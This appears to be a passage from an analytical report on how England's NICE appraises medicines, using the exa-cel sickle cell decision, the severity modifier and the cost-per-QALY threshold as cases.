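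NICE committees normally decide by consensus. The minutes that NICE (2024) published for that day record a consensus on the item before exa-cel. NICE's slides for October 2024 show that staff gave members a worksheet on which to pick one of eight ways of estimating complications and a severity weight, and to state whether £35,000 per QALY was still their limit.

Under NICE's manual, stakeholders can appeal against a final draft only on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that the recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence. A panel that upholds an appeal normally sends the case back to the committee. NICE's list of documents shows no appeal over exa-cel. Patients who lose other care because the money went to exa-cel have no comparable way to appeal.

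### More deaths than patients

The main trial had no comparison group. It enrolled 63 people, 43 of whom had received the infusion by April 2023. Researchers had followed 29 of these for at least 16 months, and 28 of the 29 had gone at least a year without a severe crisis. Before treatment, participants had averaged 4.2 severe crises a year. The committee called the results potentially life-changing, but estimating lifetime costs and QALYs from less than two years of average follow-up was difficult.

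Vertex did this with a model that followed simulated patients month by month from the age of 21. Patients on current care kept having crises and could develop 14 complications, such as stroke and kidney disease, most of which raised their risk of death. Warwick Evidence found that the model added up these risks as if each applied to a different person. As a result, it counted about four deaths per patient on current care and more than five per patient on exa-cel. NICE's Decision Support Unit, which advises on methods, confirmed the error.

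Vertex supplied a corrected version of the model but still preferred the original. Patients on current care lived to 44 on average in the original and to 50 in the corrected version. Vertex's own unpublished study put the average age at death at 40, based on about 40 deaths among 1,117 people, including the death of an eight-year-old. Warwick Evidence replied that one can't justify a model's structure by its results, and the committee used the corrected version.

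A committee discussion alone might well have missed this error. Catching it required specialists with time to examine the model in detail. Companies also have an interest in checking NICE's own analyses. In 2008 the drug company Eisai won a Court of Appeal ruling that NICE should have released a working copy of the model behind its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs.

### The disputed assumptions

NICE did not publish exa-cel's cost per QALY under any set of assumptions, only labels for how much each dispute mattered. The labels below come from NICE's May 2024 slides, except the one for durability, which dates from February. The committee's choices are in the *Committee discussion* of the final guidance.

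| Assumption | Vertex | Warwick Evidence | Committee | Effect on cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% | Large |
| Outcomes of people who drop out before infusion | Exclude | Include | Include | Large |
| Quality weight after a cure | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Moderate |
| Crises per year on current care | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | Moderate |
| Survival on current care | 50 years | 53 years | 50 years | Not given |
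| Duration of the cure | Lifelong | Lifelong, but optimistic | Plausibly lifelong | Unknown |

Discounting gives less value to costs and QALYs the further in the future they occur. This counts heavily against a one-off cure, because the health service pays at once and patients benefit over decades. Suppose a treatment costs £500,000 today and adds half a QALY a year for 50 years. Discounted at 3.5 percent a year, those 25 QALYs count as 11.7, and each costs about £42,600. At 1.5 percent they count as 17.5, and each costs about £28,600.

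NICE allows the lower rate only if patients would otherwise die or have a very severely impaired life, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and the benefits are likely to last for a very long time. In NICE's draft *Exagamglogene autotemcel for treating severe sickle cell disease* (2024), the committee found that exa-cel met none of these three conditions. After reading comments on the draft, it accepted that exa-cel met the first, but it still wanted longer follow-up for the other two.

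The same lack of follow-up left the duration of the cure uncertain. Vertex argued that no known biological mechanism could reverse the edit. Clinical experts found this convincing but said they wanted to see the effect hold for five years. Nobody presented a scenario in which the effect faded, so the committee couldn't see how much the case for the therapy depended on the effect lasting.

The longer people live on current care, the less a cure with exa-cel adds. Clinicians put life expectancy for people with repeated crises at 40 to 50 years. The committee thought Vertex's death rates fitted these patients better than Warwick Evidence's, but criticized the company for not reviewing the literature systematically.

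The quality-of-life weights came from the EQ-5D questionnaire. Participants averaged 0.81 before treatment, and Vertex added 0.11, the average gain among those with two years of data, to get 0.92. But that group had started at 0.77, so the gain took them to 0.88, and the committee adopted that weight.

Patients thought 0.81 was far too high. The trial had not recorded how recently each person had had a crisis when they filled in the questionnaire, and clinicians said that people who had just had one were unlikely to be well enough to complete it. Patients had also adapted to the disease. One who had had a donor transplant told the committee that they had never known a time without pain before it, and had not realized how much the disease affected every decision. When people rate a lifelong illness as mild, its cure looks less valuable, and wheelchair users' ratings have the same effect on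 the value of treatments that restore mobility. The committee accepted that the questionnaire might miss some of this, but kept 0.81 and used the model to lower it as complications built up.

The comments had more effect on how the committee counted crises. Its draft had counted only those that led to a hospital admission, 2.6 a year. Patients and clinicians wrote that many people stay at home during a crisis because hospital staff have disbelieved or stigmatized them. The committee switched to all crises treated in hospital, 4.2 a year, and accepted that even this was probably too low. This is a good example of what Culyer wanted from deliberation, since the testimony showed that the admissions data partly measured how hospitals treated these patients.

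Vertex was less successful in arguing that the committee should exclude the 19 percent of trial participants who dropped out before the infusion. It said that many had left for reasons specific to a trial, and that counting them would dilute the treatment's effect. The committee counted them because some NHS patients will also start the process and then return to current care.

### A cut-off at 12 QALYs

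By October 2024 the main remaining dispute was over complications, and it turned on fractions of a QALY. NICE gives a treatment's QALYs a weight of 1.2 if patients on current care can expect to lose at least 12 QALYs compared with the general population. People of the same age and sex in that population could expect 22.53. These were four of the options:

| Complication rates | QALYs on current care | QALYs lost | Weight |
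|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick Evidence: constant, from patients aged 12 to 35 | 11.00 | 11.53 | 1 |
| Vertex: constant, from patients aged 12 and over | 10.43 | 12.10 | 1.2 |
| Decision Support Unit: rising with age | 10.42 | 12.11 | 1.2 |
| Decision Support Unit: rising with age, after a five-year lag | 10.61 | 11.92 | 1 |

The Decision Support Unit preferred to include a lag because the underlying study had recorded patients' ages when they joined, not when complications occurred. The committee chose the version without one because a lag might understate complications. That argument is reasonable, but members had already seen which options cleared the cut-off. The result was also sensitive to small changes in the modeled patients. If they had started at 24 instead of 21, with slightly more women among them, the loss would have been 11.91 QALYs and the weight of 1.2, which cuts the cost per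 QALY by a sixth, would not have applied.

### What confidentiality hides

In October, exa-cel still cost more than £35,000 per QALY in all eight scenarios, even at a 1.5 percent discount rate. But the final guidance describes an optimistic scenario at that rate in which the cost per QALY falls below the committee's range. NICE doesn't explain the change. A lower price is the most likely reason, since the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology reported that a confidential price deal had allowed access. The October worksheet had included the question of whether, if Vertex offered a low enough price, the chair could approve it without another formal meeting.

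The size of the discount and the exact costs per QALY are secret. Readers know that exa-cel was above the range on the committee's preferred assumptions, but not whether it cost £36,000 or £100,000 per QALY, so they can't work out how much health other patients stand to lose. The trade report put the expected number of patients at about 50 a year. Treating them would cost about £83 million a year at the list price, but the discounted total isn't public.

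Secrecy might save the NHS money, because it lets a company offer England a discount without other countries demanding the same one. But secrecy does not meet Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition, since the public can examine most of the assumptions in this appraisal but not the resulting number.

### Weighting QALYs by who receives them

Most people with sickle cell disease in the UK come from Black African and Caribbean groups. In Vertex's unpublished study, most patients aged 12 to 35 with repeated crises lived in the most deprived two-fifths of areas. Experts told the committee that racial bias had contributed to a lack of investment in treatments and still affected patients' care. An ordinary cost-per-QALY calculation does not include ethnicity, deprivation or racial bias.

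Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis does. An analyst estimates how the QALYs gained and lost fall across social groups, and can then give more weight to those that go to groups in worse health. Suppose a treatment produces 100 QALYs, mostly for the poorer half of the population, and paying for it displaces 120 QALYs of other care:

| | Poorer half | Richer half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained | 80 | 20 | 100 |
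| QALYs displaced | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Net | +20 | −40 | −20 |

Without weights, the treatment does more harm than good. A common way to weight the poorer half's QALYs is:

weight = (lifetime QALYs of the richer half ÷ lifetime QALYs of the poorer half)^*a*

The exponent *a* represents how much society dislikes inequality in health. If the richer half can expect 70 QALYs over a lifetime and the poorer half 63, an *a* of 11 gives a weight of about 3.2. The net result becomes (3.2 × 20) − 40 = +24, and the treatment looks worthwhile. With an *a* of 6, the weight is about 1.9 and the result is −2.

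Vertex used 11, citing a 2017 paper by Robson and colleagues. Warwick Evidence objected that this figure was one clinical expert's opinion. NICE's technical staff added that the manual does not allow a numerical adjustment for health inequality, and that NICE does not consider the evidence for such weights robust enough. So the committee looked at Vertex's analysis without the weights. In the example, that means seeing the +20 and the −40 and deciding how to interpret them. Warwick Evidence also questioned how the analysis handled ethnicity and deprivation, but the committee did not discuss this in detail.

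The committee allowed for inequality in two other ways. It tolerated more uncertainty in the evidence, because scarce research funding and barriers to taking part in trials may have caused some of the gaps. It also raised the cost per QALY it would accept to between £30,000 and £35,000, above the range NICE usually applied until 2026.

Raising the limit from £30,000 to £35,000 has the same effect as multiplying exa-cel's QALYs by about 1.17. The committee therefore applied a weight for inequality without calling it one, and published no calculation to support it. The evidence for Vertex's exponent may have been thin, but the guidance contains none for choosing £35,000 over £32,000 or £45,000. Together with the severity weight, this limit allows the NHS to pay up to £42,000 for each unweighted QALY.

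If the committee's adjustment turns out to be wrong, its small size limits the damage. Members could also consider stigma and mistrust, which an index of deprived areas captures badly. But a later committee can't tell from the guidance how much inequality justifies an extra £5,000. In the draft, the committee attributed the higher limit to both inequality and innovation. In its final reasoning, it attributed the adjustment to inequality and dealt with innovation by accepting more uncertainty, but the range stayed the same.

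Members also worried that exa-cel would reach too few people to reduce inequality much. Warwick Evidence had called the expected uptake disappointingly low, given that Vertex considered 1,750 people eligible. Professional groups replied that withholding a treatment because uptake might be low would reinforce the neglect of these patients.

The result also depends on who loses care. If 90 of the 120 displaced QALYs in the example came from the poorer half, each half would lose 10 QALYs overall, and no weight for inequality could make the treatment worthwhile. The committee mentioned the opportunity cost to other NHS patients but didn't estimate how many of them were poor.

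### Managed access

Under its preferred assumptions, the committee could not recommend exa-cel for routine use. It then considered managed access, under which the NHS funds a treatment for a limited time while the company collects more evidence, before NICE decides again. To qualify, a treatment must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at its current price, and new data must be able to reduce the main uncertainties within five years. In its draft guidance, the committee had found the cost too high and Vertex's plan for collecting data inadequate.

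The scenario in which exa-cel was plausibly cost-effective used the 1.5 percent discount rate, which the committee had rejected for its main analysis. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because exa-cel may qualify for the lower rate if longer follow-up shows that patients regain nearly full health and keep it. Five years of data can't establish that a cure lasts for life, so a later committee will also have to extrapolate.

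In May 2024, Vertex planned to follow trial participants for up to three and a half more years and to use a European transplant registry. These data should show whether crises return and how many patients drop out. They will show much less about life on current care, where many of the disputes arose. For survival, complications and quality of life without exa-cel, Vertex planned to search for the best available studies at the end. The committee accepted that some questions, including life expectancy, would probably stay open. NICE's *Data collection arrangement for the single technology appraisal of exagamglogene autotemcel* (2025) places the scheme under the Innovative Medicines Fund, but the end date for data collection is blacked out.

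If the evidence is disappointing, NICE can refuse routine funding. Patients who have had the infusion would keep whatever benefit it gave them, while those still waiting could lose access to it. Refusing then would be harder than it was in March 2024, because the patients losing access would be easier to identify.

### How consistently do NICE committees decide?

Statistical studies suggest that cost per QALY explains most NICE decisions. Devlin and Parkin (2004), in *Does NICE have a cost-effectiveness threshold and what other factors influence its decisions?*, found that rejection became more likely as the cost per QALY rose, and that uncertainty and the burden of disease also helped explain the decisions. Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, analyzed the decisions NICE published by the end of 2011. Cost per QALY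 alone correctly predicted 82 percent of them, and few other factors were significant. In their most accurate model, the chance of rejection was 25 percent at £27,000 per QALY, 50 percent at £40,000 and 75 percent at £52,000.

By that record, the £35,000 limit for exa-cel was not generous, since committees had accepted about half of the treatments that cost £40,000 per QALY. The data are old, though, and can't be used to separate calculation from judgment, because a committee chooses between rival assumptions before it arrives at a cost per QALY. In the exa-cel appraisal, the committee's choices on discounting, dropouts and complications all affected that figure. Two committees could therefore apply the same threshold to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

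The October slides contain a small test of consistency, because NICE staff listed how committees had handled doubtful severity estimates in other appraisals:

- Bulevirtide, for hepatitis D: the evidence was limited, but all scenarios except one passed the cut-off, and the committee applied a weight of 1.2.
- Belumosudil, for a complication of transplants: the committee found too little evidence to settle some of the quality weights and applied no severity weight.
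- Vamorolone, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy: the committee thought the data overstated survival on current care and chose the highest weight, 1.7, in draft guidance.
- Voxelotor, for anemia caused by sickle cell disease: the estimates fell short, and the committee applied no weight even though it suspected that the model had missed some of the severity.

Exa-cel passed in five of eight scenarios and got the extra weight. Doubt about the evidence thus helped some treatments and hurt others. The diseases and data differ, so this doesn't prove that the committees were inconsistent. But a company with an estimate of 11.9 QALYs could not have predicted from these precedents whether its treatment would get the extra weight.

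## How NICE turned public concern about severity into a QALY weight

The cut-off of 12 QALYs that exa-cel narrowly cleared dates from January 2022, when NICE began giving fixed extra weights to treatments for severe conditions. NICE had asked a panel of citizens about severity in 2008. Nearly all of them wanted committees to take it into account, but nobody in that majority wanted it built into the QALY. NICE built it in anyway, and based the size of the weights mostly on how it had handled cancer drugs in the past.

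### The Citizens Council

NICE set up its Citizens Council in 2002. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, wrote in the foreword to its report *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) that NICE's advisers were qualified to judge science but had "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on patients. The Council had 30 members of the public, a cross-section of the population of England and Wales. They served for three years, with a third leaving each year, and spoke only for themselves.

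The Council met twice a year, for up to three days. Its topics usually came from NICE committees that had run into a question of values while writing guidance, according to iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016). After each meeting, NICE published the Council's report for comment and then took it to the board. In Culyer's terms, the members deliberated with each other, but NICE only consulted them, because the board made the decision.

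Twenty-six members attended the 2008 meeting on severity. They questioned NICE staff and outside experts, argued in small groups, and voted several times. At the start, 20 said NICE should take severity into account. Only six were ready to say how, and they split evenly between putting severity into the QALY and leaving it to committees' judgment. After a NICE director explained the difference between the two options, the split was five to six.

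Members then filled in the EQ-5D questionnaire about their own health. One of them, a wheelchair user, got a negative score, which meant that by NICE's measure she would be better off dead. A NICE economist replied that the questionnaire is meant for averages across a population, but this did little to reassure members who already distrusted the QALY.

They also discussed whether a severity weight would count severity twice, since the QALY already gives poor health a low value. John Cairns, a health economist, answered that the QALY measures the size of a health gain, and society may still value the same gain more when it goes to someone in poor health. He was right that these are separate questions, but he too preferred to leave the QALY unchanged.

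In the final vote, 24 of the 26 wanted NICE to consider severity, and all 24 wanted committees to do so by judgment. They thought a weighted QALY would be harder to understand than the unweighted one, which they already disliked, and just as rigid. Some feared that committees would stop thinking about severity once a formula accounted for it. The speakers may have contributed to this unanimity, since most of those who gave a view on weighting advised against it.

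In return for this freedom, the Council wanted committees to explain in words how much severity had counted. Cairns warned that a committee is often exhausted by the time it reaches a hard decision. His warning fits the findings of *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011), which reviewed selected NICE guidance and could not identify a clear case of a committee giving explicit extra weight to a severe illness that was not terminal. In one asthma appraisal, the committee instead looked for a small group of very ill patients in whom the drug was cost-effective.

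### Rescue, and the Social Value Judgements guidance

The Council's conclusions fed into *Social Value Judgements*, a guide for NICE's committees first published in 2005. NICE's board was free to reject the conclusions, and did so on the rule of rescue. According to NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006), 21 of 27 Council members thought NICE should make exceptions for some patients in imminent danger of death. They listed factors to consider, such as the chance of a longer life, the alternatives, and the burden on the NHS. The other six opposed any exception, arguing that the NHS has no duty to save life at any cost.

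The 2008 edition of the guide declined to adopt a rule of rescue, because NICE also had to consider anonymous patients who might have nobody to argue for them. The Independent's *NHS should not save patients' lives if it costs too much* reported this as NICE overruling its own citizens. It also said the drug industry had been pressing NICE to apply the rule to drugs that extended life by five or six months.

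In January 2009, NICE told its committees that they could accept a higher cost per QALY for life-extending drugs at the end of life. Shah and colleagues note that NICE considered this separate from rescue because the new rule favored patients with a particular prognosis, regardless of who they were. But the anonymous patients lose the same amount of care whether or not the policy is described as rescue.

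By 2021, NICE's separate program for very rare diseases had recommended all 13 drugs it had appraised, with limits of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. In *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, Charlton similarly argues that these decisions fit the rule of rescue and that NICE had not fully explained what else justified them, but doubts that NICE was acting out of an urge to rescue.

The last Council report that NICE lists is from November 2015. The Council's replacement, NICE Listens, recruits a new group of people for each topic and hires an outside firm to run the workshops. NICE used it for health inequalities in 2021, environmental sustainability in 2022 and the choice of guidance topics in 2023. New recruits are less likely to absorb NICE's way of thinking, but each group has to learn what a QALY is, and no group returns to ask what happened to its recommendations. NICE has also replaced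 *Social Value Judgements* with a shorter statement of principles, in which it still maintains that it cannot apply the rule of rescue.

### The end-of-life rule

Shah and colleagues give the rule's three conditions as they stood in 2011:

- Patients normally had less than 24 months to live.
- The treatment normally added at least three months of life.
- It was licensed for small groups of patients.

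If a drug met the conditions, the committee valued each added month as if the patient would spend it in normal health for their age. It then worked out how much extra weight the QALYs would need to bring the drug within the usual cost-effectiveness range. Sunitinib for kidney cancer, for example, cost about £50,000 per QALY, so its QALYs needed a weight of about 1.7 to bring that down to £30,000. In effect, this became the maximum weight for such drugs, which set their limit at £50,000 per QALY.

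The first nine drugs that committees considered under the rule were all for cancer. Three did not meet its conditions, and NICE recommended three of the other six.

NICE adopted its end-of-life rule with little evidence that the public wanted it. It had consulted on the details for five weeks. Two research projects it co-funded had concluded in 2008 that people probably did want some QALYs to count for more than others, but neither settled what the weights should be. When NICE later reviewed its methods, it found only limited evidence that people valued extending life at its end more than other treatment, and better evidence that they would give priority to severe disease in general. The old rule covered a woman with 18 months to live but not a man facing decades of disabling illness. The 2022 severity modifier was meant to cover both.

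### Absolute and proportional shortfall

Exa-cel qualified on absolute shortfall, the number of future QALYs that patients lose on current care. The modifier also measures that loss as a proportion:

absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the disease − QALYs expected with it

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the disease

The treatment gets whichever weight is higher:

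| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 95% |

Suppose patients could expect 15 QALYs without their disease and can expect 1.5 with it. Their absolute shortfall is 13.5 QALYs and their proportional shortfall is 13.5 ÷ 15, or 90 percent. Both fall in the middle row, so a new treatment gets a weight of 1.2. If better care raised the 1.5 QALYs to 3.1, the shortfalls would be 11.9 QALYs and 79 percent, and the treatment would get no extra weight. It would get a weight of 1.7 only if patients could expect 0.75 QALYs or fewer.

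*Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) sets out how to calculate these figures, with future QALYs discounted at 3.5 percent a year. The calculation includes only future health, so it leaves out the years of good health already lost by someone who has been ill since childhood.

NICE uses both absolute and proportional shortfall because they work differently with age. Absolute shortfall favors the young, who have more QALYs to lose. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculate that a five-year-old could expect more than 12.5 QALYs on current care and still qualify for a weight of 1.2. From about age 62, the average person has fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so even immediate death would not normally meet the absolute cut-off. Older patients therefore have to qualify on proportional shortfall.

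As with exa-cel, a weight works like a higher threshold. The government increased NICE's standard range in April 2026, so the limits per unweighted QALY are now higher than when the modifier began:

| Weight | Limit before April 2026 | Limit since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20,000 to £30,000 | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| 1.2 | £24,000 to £36,000 | £30,000 to £42,000 |
| 1.7 | £34,000 to £51,000 | £42,500 to £59,500 |

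For a drug that adds half a QALY, the top of the current range justifies an extra cost of £17,500 per patient with no severity weight, £21,000 with a weight of 1.2, and £29,750 with a weight of 1.7.

### Where the numbers came from

Wailoo and colleagues, most of whom work at NICE, explain how it chose the cut-offs and weights. NICE wanted the change to be neutral in opportunity cost, meaning that the new rule should displace about as much other care as the end-of-life rule had. It used past appraisals to look for cut-offs and weights that would give the same average weight per decision as the old rule.

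The arithmetic is easy to check on their larger sample of 464 past decisions. The end-of-life rule had applied to 81 of them. At a weight of 1.7 for those and 1 for the rest, the average is about 1.12. Under the severity modifier, 136 decisions would have had a weight of 1.2 and 38 a weight of 1.7:

(290 × 1 + 136 × 1.2 + 38 × 1.7) ÷ 464 = 1.116

Many other combinations would have met the same target, such as a single weight of 1.31 for all 174 severe cases. Cost neutrality roughly determines the total extra weight, but it doesn't determine who should get it. NICE took that total from the end-of-life rule, which it was dropping partly because the evidence of public support for the rule was weak.

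The calculation also treats every decision as equally expensive. A drug for 50 patients counts as much as a drug for 5,000, so two sets of decisions with the same average weight could displace quite different amounts of care. Wailoo and colleagues call this equal treatment a pragmatic simplification.

By NICE's own test, the modifier has worked as planned. In 91 decisions up to August 2024, the average weight was 1.125, and committees applied extra weight in 32 of them. Drug companies had complained that committees were using the modifier less than expected. These figures don't support that complaint, although 91 decisions is a small sample.

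The fixed formula has not ended arguments in individual appraisals. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, a study from the consultancy Lumanity, found 41 appraisals in which the company claimed a severity weight. The external assessors disagreed at least in part with 15 of the claims. Wailoo and colleagues found that one treatment, a drug combination for lung cancer, would probably have qualified under the end-of-life rule but got no weight from the modifier because its proportional shortfall was just below the 85 percent cutoff.

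### Enhertu for HER2-low breast cancer

NICE spread the same total weight over more diseases, so the treatments that used to receive all of it got less. The best-known case is trastuzumab deruxtecan (Enhertu), an antibody joined to a chemotherapy drug. NICE appraised it for advanced breast cancers with low levels of the protein HER2. In the main trial, DESTINY-Breast04, patients lived for a median of 23.4 months on Enhertu and 16.8 on standard chemotherapy.

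On those figures, Enhertu would very likely have met the end-of-life rule's conditions on survival and got a weight of about 1.7. Under the modifier it got 1.2. For the patient in the example above, who could otherwise expect 15 QALYs, a proportional shortfall of 95 percent leaves 0.75 QALYs, which is one year of life at a quality weight of 0.75. The old rule had allowed up to two years. Patients with one to two years to live, such as many in the Enhertu trial, were therefore likely to drop from the highest weight to the middle one. The absolute measure doesn't help them either, because in the past appraisals every group that lost more than 18 QALYs had an average age below 20.

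The change makes a large difference to the price NICE can accept. Enhertu's real figures are confidential, but a hypothetical drug that adds 0.4 QALYs for an extra £20,000 costs £50,000 per QALY. With a weight of 1.7, that falls to about £29,400 per weighted QALY, inside the range that applied in 2024. With a weight of 1.2, it falls only to about £41,700, and the manufacturer would have to cut the extra cost to £14,400 to reach £30,000.

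NICE's final guidance in July 2024 did not recommend Enhertu for these patients. The committee could question the survival estimates, as the exa-cel committee did, but it could not decide that incurable breast cancer belonged in the top severity category. Wailoo points out that severity is the only consideration that NICE's manual gives a fixed numerical definition and weight. The exa-cel committee chose its own allowance for health inequality.

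The manufacturers, Daiichi Sankyo and AstraZeneca, blamed the modifier for the refusal. The charity Breast Cancer Now argued in *Setting the bar too high* that the modifier was blocking access to life-extending drugs. The industry's trade association, the ABPI, made a broader case in *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*. A five-year agreement with the government capped NHS spending on branded medicines and required companies to pay back anything above the cap, so the association argued that the government could afford to be more ambitious. This is a serious objection to strict cost neutrality, but it holds only while the cap lasts, and a NICE recommendation has no such end date.

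In a September 2024 board paper, NICE accepted that most drugs that would have met the old end-of-life criteria now got a lower weight, and said that the modifier was designed to do this. It added that 20 of the 22 decisions on such drugs under the new modifier had been positive. This is good evidence that the modifier did not exclude late-stage cancer drugs in general. It is weaker evidence that the lower weight made no difference, because the count leaves out how far companies had to cut their prices and how long patients waited.

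A fixed weight can make decisions easier to follow, although members of the Citizens Council had worried that a weighted QALY would do the opposite. Anyone could see that Enhertu had a weight of 1.2 and what a weight of 1.7 would have done, which is more than readers can learn from a committee that took severity "into consideration". But outsiders could not see the reason for the cut-off in the formula.

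### What the public wants, before and after deliberation

The strongest evidence that NICE's cut-offs are too strict comes from *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, which reports an Office of Health Economics survey of 997 people in England and Wales. On average, respondents considered a condition severe if it caused a loss of about 50 percent of future health, and very severe if the loss was about 65 percent. NICE's cut-offs are 85 and 95 percent.

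The survey estimated weights with a person trade-off, in which people compare groups of patients of different sizes. If someone thinks a health gain for 100 very ill patients is as good as the same gain for 175 mildly ill patients, they are giving the very ill patients' gain a weight of 1.75. The median weight leveled off at about that value once patients had lost around 65 percent of their future health. In the 2026 journal version, *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, the researchers caution that their results for absolute shortfall are not directly comparable with NICE's cut-offs, because NICE discounts future QALYs.

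Adopting these preferences would affect much more than a few cancer drugs. The average proportional shortfall was 64 percent in the 91 decisions that Wailoo and colleagues studied, so the average treatment that NICE appraises would count as severe by the public's cutoffs, and nearly as very severe. A weight that applies to most new drugs works much like a higher threshold for new drugs in general. Many of the patients who lose care to pay for these drugs may be severely ill too, and their lost QALYs would then deserve the same weight.

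NICE Listens discussed severity in 2025. A research firm recruited 30 people, and 23 of them completed four workshops totalling ten hours between July and September. They heard from experts with different views and role-played a NICE committee. Like the survey's respondents, many initially accepted that severe conditions should get more weight. Hardly any had known that the NHS pays for new treatments by displacing other care. Once they learned this, many became less comfortable with the extra weight and said NICE should use it infrequently and for highly effective treatments.

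In the third workshop, 24 participants scored four hypothetical treatments by priority:

| Condition | NICE's weight | Average priority score |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Asthma | 1 | 7.0 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The asthma treatment, which had no severity weight, scored well above the pancreatic cancer treatment. Participants liked that it would help a very large number of people. The cancer treatment would add only two months of life, mostly for people over 70. The treatment for spinal muscular atrophy came first, but mainly because the disease affects young children. NICE's modifier depends on how much health patients have lost, but these participants cared at least as much about how much health a treatment would restore. Given this evidence, the Citizens Council's preference for judgment makes sense because a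 weight for severity alone leaves out most of what participants considered.

Participants preferred the severity modifier to the end-of-life rule but were unhappy that a third of the modifier's uses were still for terminal or incurable cancers. They widely assumed that such drugs add a few weeks or months of poor-quality life, whereas the median gain in the Enhertu trial was more than six months, so their unhappiness should not be read as a judgment of Enhertu. The term "end of life" also had a loose meaning in the workshops, covering old age as well as fatal illness.

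Most participants opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, partly because they feared a public backlash. A few, mostly younger people from ethnic minorities, strongly supported it. Following the majority here has the weakness that Daniels saw in voting, because the people who would be outvoted have the most at stake.

The survey has a large, representative sample and produces numbers, but not people's reasons for them. In the workshops, people changed their minds and could explain why, but 23 participants are too few to represent a country, and NICE helped shape what they heard. The participants also found it very hard to discuss actual numbers. Weights of 1.2 and 1.7 seemed arbitrary to them, and some asked why there wasn't a sliding scale. Some wanted NICE to raise its standard threshold, even though that would displace more of the care they were worried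 about.

### No new weights before 2027

NICE decided not to change the modifier immediately after the dialogue. It plans instead to combine the two methods. A larger preference study began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026). The dialogue's recommendations include testing whether the weights 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values, and how the size of a treatment's benefit affects people's choices.

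Other changes have altered the effect of the weights. The limit for drugs like Enhertu fell from about £50,000 per QALY under the end-of-life rule to £36,000 with a weight of 1.2, and the higher threshold has since raised it to £42,000. In August 2026, NICE also adopted new quality weights for the EQ-5D, based on a version of the questionnaire with five levels per heading instead of three. Its consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, predicted that most treatments would keep the same severity weight. But in a sample of 39 past decisions, the new values made cancer drugs more cost-effective. Outside cancer, they made drugs that improved quality of life without prolonging life less cost-effective, even though participants in the dialogue had cared more about quality of life than length.

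Even clear results in 2027 may not settle the weights. In *Questions from the public* (2025), NICE said it would consider what the findings mean for its methods, but would have to work within government policy and the rules on managing public money. If the public turns out to want much larger weights, NICE will have to find the money or explain why it is keeping the current ones.

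## Who sets NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold

NICE's standard cost-effectiveness threshold, which its severity weights adjust, was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for two decades. It rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026 because of a trade deal with the United States, and ministers now have the legal power to set it.

### A range taken from past decisions

NICE started work in 1999 without an official threshold. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), it adopted the range in 2004 because the range matched what its committees had already been accepting. The range also seemed a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. Past decisions show what committees were willing to pay for a QALY, but not what other patients lost as a result.

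Researchers have also tried to estimate what a QALY is worth to the public. *The social value of a QALY* started from the sum that British transport planners use for preventing a death and produced estimates from £10,000 to £70,000, depending on the model. NICE's range falls within these estimates, but so would many others. If the public values a QALY at £70,000, that is a reason to increase the NHS budget, but not to spend £70,000 of the existing budget on one QALY when the same money would buy several elsewhere.

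NICE and the government give different reasons why the range lasted so long. NICE points out that no government since 1999 had decided to change it, while the Department of Health and Social Care says that only NICE's board could. These accounts are compatible, because the board had the power but NICE holds that government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, so each could leave the matter to the other. Lowering the range would also have been awkward after 2018, when the department wrote it into an agreement with the drug industry. NICE had reduced the pressure to raise it by setting higher limits for particular groups, such as patients at the end of life or with very rare diseases.

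### What the NHS gives up for a QALY

The best-known attempt to measure the opportunity cost is by Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, and colleagues. Their 2015 study compared local NHS bodies, which spend different amounts on cancer, heart disease and other groups of conditions. If areas that spend more on heart disease have fewer deaths from it, the difference gives a rough idea of what extra money achieves. Suppose an extra £1 million prevents eight deaths, and preventing each death adds 9 QALYs. The NHS then gains 72 QALYs at a cost of about £13,900 each.

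The real calculation was harder because areas with sicker people tend to spend more and also have more deaths, so a simple comparison could make spending look harmful. The researchers therefore relied on differences in spending linked to factors that they assumed affected deaths only through spending. They converted the deaths prevented into QALYs, extended the results to conditions where care mostly improves quality of life, and averaged across conditions, weighting each by the share of extra money it tends to receive. The result was £12,936 per QALY.

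The treatment in the running example costs £60,000 more than current care and gains 2 QALYs. At Claxton's figure of £12,936 per QALY, the same £60,000 would produce about 4.6 QALYs elsewhere in the NHS, so the population loses 2.6 QALYs for each patient treated. NICE could have approved the treatment under its old range, since the cost is exactly £30,000 per QALY.

*The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists four estimates from a core group of researchers, including later ones by Lomas and colleagues (2019) and Martin and colleagues (2021):

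| Estimate | Cost per QALY | QALYs that £60,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Claxton and colleagues, earlier version | £18,317 | 3.3 |
| Claxton and colleagues, 2015 | £12,936 | 4.6 |
| Lomas and colleagues | £5,000 to £15,000 | 4 to 12 |
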